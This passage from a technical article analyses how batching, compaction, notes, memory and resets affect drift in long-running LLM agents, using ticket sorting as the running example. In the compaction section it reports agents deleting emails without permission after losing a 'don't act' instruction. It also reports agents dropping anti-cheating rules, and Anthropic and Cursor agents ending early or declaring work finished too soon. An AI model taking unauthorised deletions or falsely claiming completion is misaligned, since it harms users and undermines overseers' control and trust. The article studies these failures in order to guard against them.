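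The models' own earlier answers were part of the cause. Xie and Alanwar stopped the output just before a chosen item and replaced the earlier verdicts with ones from another batch, but kept all the item texts. This changed 7 to 23% of the decisions on the chosen item. Replacing the neighbouring items' texts and keeping the verdicts changed 9 to 26%. So something like conversational inertia can occur inside a single reply, within 25 items.

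Chen and colleagues found that shuffling the items had little effect on how often models got a total right, but a success rate for totals can't show whether individual answers changed. *Class Imbalance and Batch Effects in LLM-Based Screening for Systematic Reviews* (2026) shows how a single score can mislead. In one literature review, batching raised the F2 score, which penalises missed studies more than false alarms, from 0.37 to 0.46, but 85 individual decisions got worse and only 29 got better. An operator might accept that trade when screening abstracts, but probably not when closing customers' accounts.

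Processing each item in isolation makes its label independent of its neighbours, but whether it also makes the label more accurate depends on the model and the task. Xie and Alanwar compared the label a model gave an item on its own with the majority label from 15 batches. Where the two differed, the majority label matched the human label more than half the time for four of the ten combinations of model and task.

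Asking several questions about one ticket is less of a problem. In Pipal and colleagues' test, asking for up to ten labels per tweet lowered the scores of seven of the eight models by no more than 2.2 points. Splitting an item into separate steps can also introduce errors, because a mistake in one step can affect the next. *Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination* (2026) describes how a wrong product classification can bias the later choice of tax rate and exemptions. It therefore makes sense to isolate tickets from each other but ask for a ticket's category and urgency in the same call.

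### What isolation loses, and how to restore it

The most obvious loss is duplicate detection, since an agent can't recognise a repeated ticket if it has never seen the first one. A long session isn't reliable either, because the model in Serval's ledger often mistook new records for old ones. An ordinary program can catch some duplicates by keeping a table of customer and order numbers. Finding duplicates with different wording by comparing every pair among 10,000 tickets would take about 50 million comparisons. Instead, a text search can pick the three most similar earlier tickets for each new one, and a fresh call can decide whether any of them is the same complaint.

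*Consistent categories* are also harder to maintain with fresh starts. Suppose the model files tickets that mention both a double charge and a login problem under billing 70% of the time and under account access 30% of the time. In fresh calls, two such tickets will get the same label only 58% of the time. In a single session, the model might copy its first choice, which makes the labels consistent but could make them all wrong. A written rule, such as "a double charge always goes under billing", solves this without a history. A fixed set of worked examples, like the two per category that Pipal and colleagues used, does too. A bad example can still mislead the model, but it affects ticket 1 and ticket 9,000 equally, and a person can correct it before the run.

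Worked examples can't help if the agent has to invent the categories itself. One call might choose "payments", another "billing" and a third "charges". The agent can instead propose categories from a sample of 200 tickets, and the operator can edit that list and use it for the whole run.

A fresh start for every item makes comparative grading harder because the model has no other items to compare with. The four larger models Xie and Alanwar tested gave many comments the same harm level when judging them alone, but were better at ranking harmful comments above harmless ones when judging them in batches. Pipal and colleagues similarly found that several models identified a tweet's topic more accurately in larger batches, perhaps because seeing other tweets made the boundaries between topics clearer.

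A rubric that describes each level, with one graded example per level, gives every ticket the same points of comparison. If the goal is to find the 50 most urgent tickets, fresh calls can first reduce the 10,000 to a few hundred candidates. A second round can then compare those candidates in pairs, showing each pair in both orders to cancel out any preference for the first or second position.

*Learned shortcuts* also disappear, along with the faster starts that Qin and colleagues saw in continuing sessions. An agent that looks up the refund policy for each of 10,000 tickets will read 10 million tokens if the policy is 1,000 tokens long. Putting the policy in the cached instructions costs the equivalent of about one million. A tested lookup tool can replace the scripts an agent would otherwise write, and a person can check it for faults like the 130-contact limit before thousands of tickets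 depend on it.

Some tickets need to be read together. *SCBO* (2026), which uses models to predict people's survey answers, notes that answers about the same underlying attitude are strongly correlated, so asking about each one separately discards useful information. Five messages from one customer about the same late parcel are similarly related. The harness can group them and treat the customer as the item, so that the agent sees the whole complaint but nothing from other customers.

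## What do summaries, notes and periodic resets carry forward?

An operator who wants neither a full session nor a fresh call for every ticket can keep part of the run's history and discard the rest. The part that survives may include mistakes. Suppose that at ticket 12 the agent files a double charge under "account access", when it belongs under billing. Whether this affects later tickets depends on what the harness keeps:

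| Option | What it keeps | What it loses | Channel of drift still open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sliding window | The last few tickets and answers | Everything older | Context, through recent answers |
| Periodic clearing | Only what came after the last reset | All earlier tickets and answers | Context, until the next reset |
| Dropping old tool outputs | Tickets, reasoning, actions and answers | Earlier database results and file contents | Context, through the agent's own words |
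| Compaction | A summary, sometimes with recent tickets | Whatever the summary omits | Context, through the summary |
| Written notes | Whatever the agent saves | Whatever it doesn't save | Files and memory |
| Helper agents with their own context | Each helper's report | The helper's working | Context, through reports to the main agent |

None of these options closes the other channels, such as a changed database or a new model version.

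With a sliding window of 20 tickets, the mistake can continue after the original ticket has left the window, as bad moves did in Wan and colleagues' maze experiment. Suppose every tenth ticket is a double charge, and 80% of the time the agent gives it the same label as the previous double charge. The agent will repeat the mistake four times on average, over about 40 tickets, because each copy becomes the example for the next. If the harness instead clears the whole context after every 20 tickets, the mistake is gone before the next double charge arrives at ticket 22.

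Dropping old tool outputs removes the payment record that shows two charges but leaves the wrong label in the context. The agent then handles later tickets with a bad example in its context and no evidence against it.

Suppose an agent wrongly labels a double charge as "account access" on ticket 12. When the agent's context is compacted into a summary, the mistake may be deleted or turned into a rule, such as "double charges go under account access". The rule is more dangerous than the single example because it covers every later double charge, and the agent can no longer check the original case. A written note can do the same damage and also survive a full reset. If a helper agent handles ticket 12, the wrong label still goes into the results, but it affects later tickets only if the helper's report mentions it.

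### Hiding old tool outputs

Old tool outputs are an obvious thing to remove, because they fill most of the context in many agent jobs. In a preliminary test by Lindenbauer, Slinko and colleagues (2025), in *The Complexity Trap*, they made up about 84% of the tokens in a programming agent's average turn. The main experiment compared hiding outputs more than ten turns old with summarising older turns, on 500 programming tasks. Some of the results, with the average cost per task:

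| Model | Full history | Old outputs hidden | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 17.0%, $1.12 | 15.0%, $0.55 | 16.0%, $0.50 |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 53.4%, $1.29 | 54.8%, $0.61 | 53.8%, $0.64 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 32.8%, $0.41 | 35.6%, $0.18 | 36.0%, $0.24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with thinking | 40.4%, $0.56 | 36.4%, $0.24 | 31.4%, $0.25 |

Summarising the outputs and hiding them both roughly halved the cost, and summaries had no consistent advantage. Part of the reason is that two of the models took 13 to 15% more turns with summaries than with hidden outputs. Lindenbauer and colleagues suggest that summaries obscure signs of failure that would otherwise lead the agent to stop. But both methods made Gemini with thinking clearly worse, so neither is safe for every model.

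The number of turns to keep also depends on the harness. Keeping ten worked well in one harness but badly in OpenHands. There, hiding outputs worked as well as using summaries only after the researchers raised the number to 58. OpenHands keeps failed attempts in the history, so ten of its turns probably contain less useful information.

*Masking Stale Observations Helps Search Agents* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a later study, found that hiding old outputs produced large gains for some models and losses for others. One Qwen model's accuracy rose from 62.9% to 74.6%, while a stronger model, Tongyi-DeepResearch, fell from 80.7% to 79.6%. The open model gpt-oss-120b lost 4.8 points on one set of questions and gained 8.0 on another. Hiding outputs also led agents to search more. The Qwen model made about 53 extra tool calls per question, so some of its gain came from extra work.

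A ticket agent that makes one or two short lookups has less to gain. Keeping long results out of the context from the start may be simpler. For example, code can read the whole order history and return only the refund amount. *LOCA-bench* (2026) calls this programmatic tool calling.

### What summaries leave out

A summary can preserve an agent's performance while losing its rules. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) compared five ways of compacting long research and programming sessions. Having the model write its own summary worked as well as any alternative. Saving the full history to a file, so that the agent could look up missing details, didn't improve performance.

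Using a cheaper model to write the summaries was risky for some agents. When Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote them, GPT-5.4's score for reproducing research papers fell from 0.59 to 0.43, while Claude Opus 4.6 showed no clear loss. These figures are rough because they come from only three papers, with two runs of each.

Agents lost rules in a task that required them to rebuild existing software. The opening prompt contained three rules against cheating, such as a ban on using the internet. The first summary omitted an average of 0.92 of these rules, the tenth 1.93 and the thirtieth 2.65, even though the model was instructed to keep constraints when summarising. Each summary is based on the one before, so a lost rule rarely returns. But the increase may be partly due to combining results from different models. GPT-5.3-Codex omitted 2.73 rules per summary and Opus 4.6 only 0.51, so the average would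 also rise if more of the late summaries came from Codex.

Salle and colleagues also examined 44 real coding sessions in which users had given 269 instructions. Compaction lost 6% of the instructions about what to build, 36% of those about how to work and 37% of those about what to leave alone. They think this is because an agent can work out what it is building by rereading its files, but an instruction given in conversation exists nowhere else. In a ticket run, the twelve categories would probably survive because the agent uses them constantly, but a rule such as "never close a ticket that mentions a lawyer" is more likely to disappear.

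Dropping an instruction from a summary can do serious harm when the agent can delete things. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, asked gpt-oss-120b to suggest emails for deletion, with the instruction "don't act until I tell you to". In 100 sessions, the agent deleted nothing before compaction, but afterwards it deleted emails without permission in 30. The summary had dropped the instruction in 75 sessions, and the agent deleted emails in 28 of those (37%), compared with 2 of the 25 where the summary kept it (8%). Restating the instruction after compaction reduced the sessions with deletions from 30 to 13.

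In the larger test, summaries kept only 17% of such instructions. Many of the histories were unrelated conversations joined together, which may have made a single instruction easier to lose. Keeping a separate list of instructions and attaching it to each summary preserved more than 90%. Asking for better summaries helped much less, preserving under 40% in the chat test. A ticket harness already has the opening instructions, so it can insert the original text after every summary. It needs a separate list only for instructions that arrive during the run.

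*CompactionRL* (2026) found that compaction generally improved models by letting them work beyond a single context window, and that training a model on its own summaries helped further.

### When notes collapse

An agent that keeps rewriting its notes can lose nearly all of them in one step. *Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu et al., 2025) describes a case from AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated everyday apps. After each task, the model rewrote its whole file of advice to itself. At step 60, the file had 18,282 tokens and accuracy was 66.7%. At the next step, the model cut the file to 122 tokens and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% it achieved without the file. This is a single case, so it shows that such a loss can happen but not how often.

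ACE, an alternative to having the model rewrite its whole file of advice, stores each piece of advice as a separate entry with counts of how often it has helped or harmed. The model proposes changes, and ordinary code adds or updates the entries, so one bad rewrite can't erase the file. On agent tasks, ACE scored an average of 10.6% higher than other strong methods.

ACE would also preserve a wrong entry about double charges. Its counts can expose a bad entry only if the agent finds out that it has made a mistake, and the agent rarely learns that it has mislabelled a ticket.

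*Towards self-driving codebases*, by Lin at the coding company Cursor, recommends that agents rewrite their notes often instead of adding to them, as one measure against drift. Notes that only grow will fill up with outdated advice, so there is a case for rewriting them. But if notes are kept as separate entries, an old one can be deleted without asking the model to rewrite the rest.

### Following past cases, right or wrong

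An agent can also save every finished item and retrieve the most similar ones when a new item arrives. Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, tested this on 1,200 to 2,392 similar tasks in a row, which is closer to a real batch job than most drift experiments. GPT-4o mini answered questions about hospital records, planned short drives and classified network traffic by type of attack. For each task, it read between one and four past cases. Its success rates were:

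| Cases in memory | Hospital records | Driving | Network traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting cases only | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| Every finished case added | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Cases approved by a model added | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Cases checked against the right answer added | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

The more closely a new task resembled a saved case, the more closely the agent's output resembled the saved output. To test the effect of errors, Xiong and colleagues repeated the driving task with the same retrieved cases but replaced the agent's saved outputs with correct ones. The agent performed better with the correct outputs, and when it saved every case, the gap widened over the run. This is good evidence that the saved mistakes caused some of the later ones.

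In network traffic classification, the task most like ticket sorting, saving every answer made almost no difference to accuracy. Saving only checked answers raised it by three points. Removing cases that had led to poor results raised it further, to 67.7%, when the program judged results against the correct answers. When a model judged them instead, removal lowered accuracy from 60.7% to 53.1%, so removing cases based on a weak judge's ratings can make a memory worse.

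This kind of memory retrieves past tickets by similarity rather than recency, so a double charge at ticket 9,000 could bring back the mistake from ticket 12.

Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, found that agents usually did better when they saved raw records of past cases instead of general lessons. They tested three models on household, shopping and science tasks in simulated settings, and raw records gave better results in seven of the nine combinations of model and task. Their own method beat both in all nine, sometimes by very little. It keeps the raw records, works out temporary advice for each new task when this seems useful, and then discards the advice.

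One possible reason is that an agent can relearn a wrong lesson from its own records. If a note leads the agent to file double charges under account access, its records will contain more examples of that mistake. An agent that later looks for patterns in those records may write the same note again, even if someone has deleted the original. The evidence for this loop is only a statistical association. The agents in these tests also had a record of which attempts had succeeded, and a ticket agent rarely has one.

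### The same wrong answer, different repairs

When an agent gives an outdated answer, the fault could be in what it saved, what it retrieved or how it used what it read. Suppose the refund limit rises from $50 to $80 at ticket 3,000, and at ticket 6,000 the agent still quotes $50. If the agent never saved the new limit, the operator has to change how the agent takes notes. If it saved the new limit but its search returns only the old one, the operator has to fix the search. If it read both and chose the wrong one, marking the current limit clearly or using a stronger model may help.

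Zhu, Ro and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agents Are Aging Too*, built a test to tell these faults apart. It covered ten memory systems and six models in about 400 runs of 50 to 200 simulated sessions. The sessions were short, and 50 of them came to only about 122,000 tokens. The researchers asked the same questions under three conditions:

- *A*₁ is accuracy when the agent uses its own memory as usual.
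- *A*₂ is accuracy when a perfect search finds the relevant parts of that memory.
- *A*₃ is accuracy when the agent receives the relevant parts of the original history.

The retrieval error is *A*₂ − *A*₁, the saving error is *A*₃ − *A*₂, and the error in using the information is 1 − *A*₃. If the three accuracies were 60%, 65% and 95%, for example, saving would account for 30 of the 40 points lost and retrieval for only 5, so a better search engine would help little. Zhu and colleagues treat the result as an indication of the likely fault, since the stages can affect each other.

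No memory system was best at everything, and one that tracks changes well may be terrible at keeping facts that never change. With the model gpt-6-luna, a simple searchable store of the original text lost no facts, but the agent gave outdated values for 54% of the facts that had changed. With a memory that kept rewriting itself, the agent gave outdated values for only 4% of the changed facts, but the memory had lost 97% of the facts in the test by the end.

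A stronger model improved only the stages it carried out. It could write better notes, for example, but it couldn't use a passage that the search had failed to return. Replacing the model partway through a run had little effect on stores of original text, but memories that a model rewrites could lose facts they had kept until then. An operator who changes models during a run should therefore recheck the notes afterwards.

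### What Anthropic and Cursor reset

Engineers at Anthropic and Cursor have used resets on long programming projects, for somewhat different reasons. Their accounts describe what worked for them but include no controlled measurements of drift.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to finish early when it seemed to be near its context limit, which Anthropic calls "context anxiety". Compaction did not stop this, so Anthropic's harness used full resets instead. Claude Opus 4.5 largely lacked the habit, and an Anthropic engineer went back to one continuous session with compaction. A reset schedule that suits one model may therefore be unnecessary for the next.

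According to a conference write-up by AI Engineer, an earlier Anthropic harness carried over between sessions a structured list of features, a progress file, the code's version history and a record of which features had passed their tests. Most of this is exact information that a program can check.

Cursor ran hundreds of agents for about a week to build a web browser. In the version that Lin describes in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, a judge agent decided at the end of each cycle whether to continue, and the next cycle started fresh. Lin reports that periodic fresh starts were still needed to combat drift and tunnel vision. In a later design, each worker had its own copy of the code and sent back a single report, including any concerns and departures from the plan. In an earlier version, agents had summaries, rewritten notes and reminders, but they still stopped at random and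 declared the work finished too soon. Lin attributes this to giving one agent too many roles, so better resets might not have fixed it.

### Choosing what survives a reset

For a run of separate tickets, a sensible rule is that code keeps the exact state, people check the lessons, and past outputs stay out of the context. Suppose the harness resets the agent after ticket 500:

| Information at the reset | What the harness does with it |
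|---|---|
| The instructions and twelve categories | Inserts the original text again |
| 500 tickets are finished | Keeps the count in a database |
| A customer has already had a refund | Looks this up if the same customer writes again |
| The agent's note: "Double charges go under account access" | Holds it until a person has checked it |
| The agent's note: "The billing system is down" | Checks the system's status before the next ticket |
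| The 500 finished replies | Stores them in a log that the agent can't read |

The person checking the first note will see that it is wrong and can replace it with "Double charges always go under billing". A program can then search the log for other double charges filed under account access, including ticket 12, and send them to be relabelled. Checking notes takes much less work than reviewing 500 replies, because a session should produce only a few. Fixed fields also leave less room for the kind of remark that passed attitudes from one agent to another in Imas and colleagues' experiment.

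Keeping all past outputs out of the context is a cautious default. An operator can still add a few corrected tickets to the instructions as worked examples, since checked cases helped in Xiong and colleagues' tests. The log also preserves the raw records, which did better than stored lessons in *More Memory, Worse Agents*. Anyone who later doubts a rule can check the original tickets instead of relying on the agent's summary.

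### Setting the reset interval

To choose how often to reset, an operator can run several trial sessions with labelled tickets in random order and plot the error rate by position since the last reset. If *e*(*j*) is the error rate at position *j*, and a reset costs as much as *R* errors, the average cost per ticket with a reset every *n* tickets is

*C*(*n*) = (*R* + *e*(1) + *e*(2) + … + *e*(*n*)) / *n*.

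The best interval is the *n* with the lowest *C*(*n*). Continuing for one more ticket lowers the average only if that ticket's error rate is below the average cost so far. For example, the trial sessions might give these results:

| Position since reset | Error rate | Average cost if the reset comes at the end of this row and is free | Same, if each reset costs 0.3 errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | 4% | 4.0% | 10.0% |
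| 6–20 | 2% | **2.5%** | 4.0% |
| 21–40 | 3% | 2.8% | **3.5%** |
| 41–80 | 4% | 3.4% | 3.8% |
| 81–160 | 6% | 4.7% | 4.9% |

Of these intervals, resetting every 20 tickets is best if resets are free, and every 40 is best if each reset costs as much as 0.3 errors, or 60 cents if correcting an error costs $2. Searching for the exact optimum would gain little, because the average changes slowly near its lowest point. An 80% chance of distinguishing a 2% error rate from a 3% one would also require about 3,800 labelled tickets in each row.

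The high error rate at the start suggests that the agent learns something from its first few tickets. If the operator can put that information in the instructions and bring the starting error rate down to 2%, fresh calls will do as well as the best part of the session, and the operator won't need to choose a reset interval. Fresh calls are also better if performance drops at the second ticket and then stays level, as effort did in Froger and colleagues' phone tasks, because a reset every 20 tickets would then help only one ticket in 20.

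The operator can also compare whole sessions. If the tenth session has more errors than the first, even with tickets in random order, something may be carrying over despite the resets. More frequent resets won't fix that, and if they work by compaction they can make it worse, because each compaction can lose information. On the research papers, GPT-5.3-Codex scored 0.38 when compaction began at 160,000 tokens and about 0.60 when it began at 260,000 or later, though Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 showed no clear difference. The operator can check whether the notes are causing the errors by deleting them and running the same tickets again.
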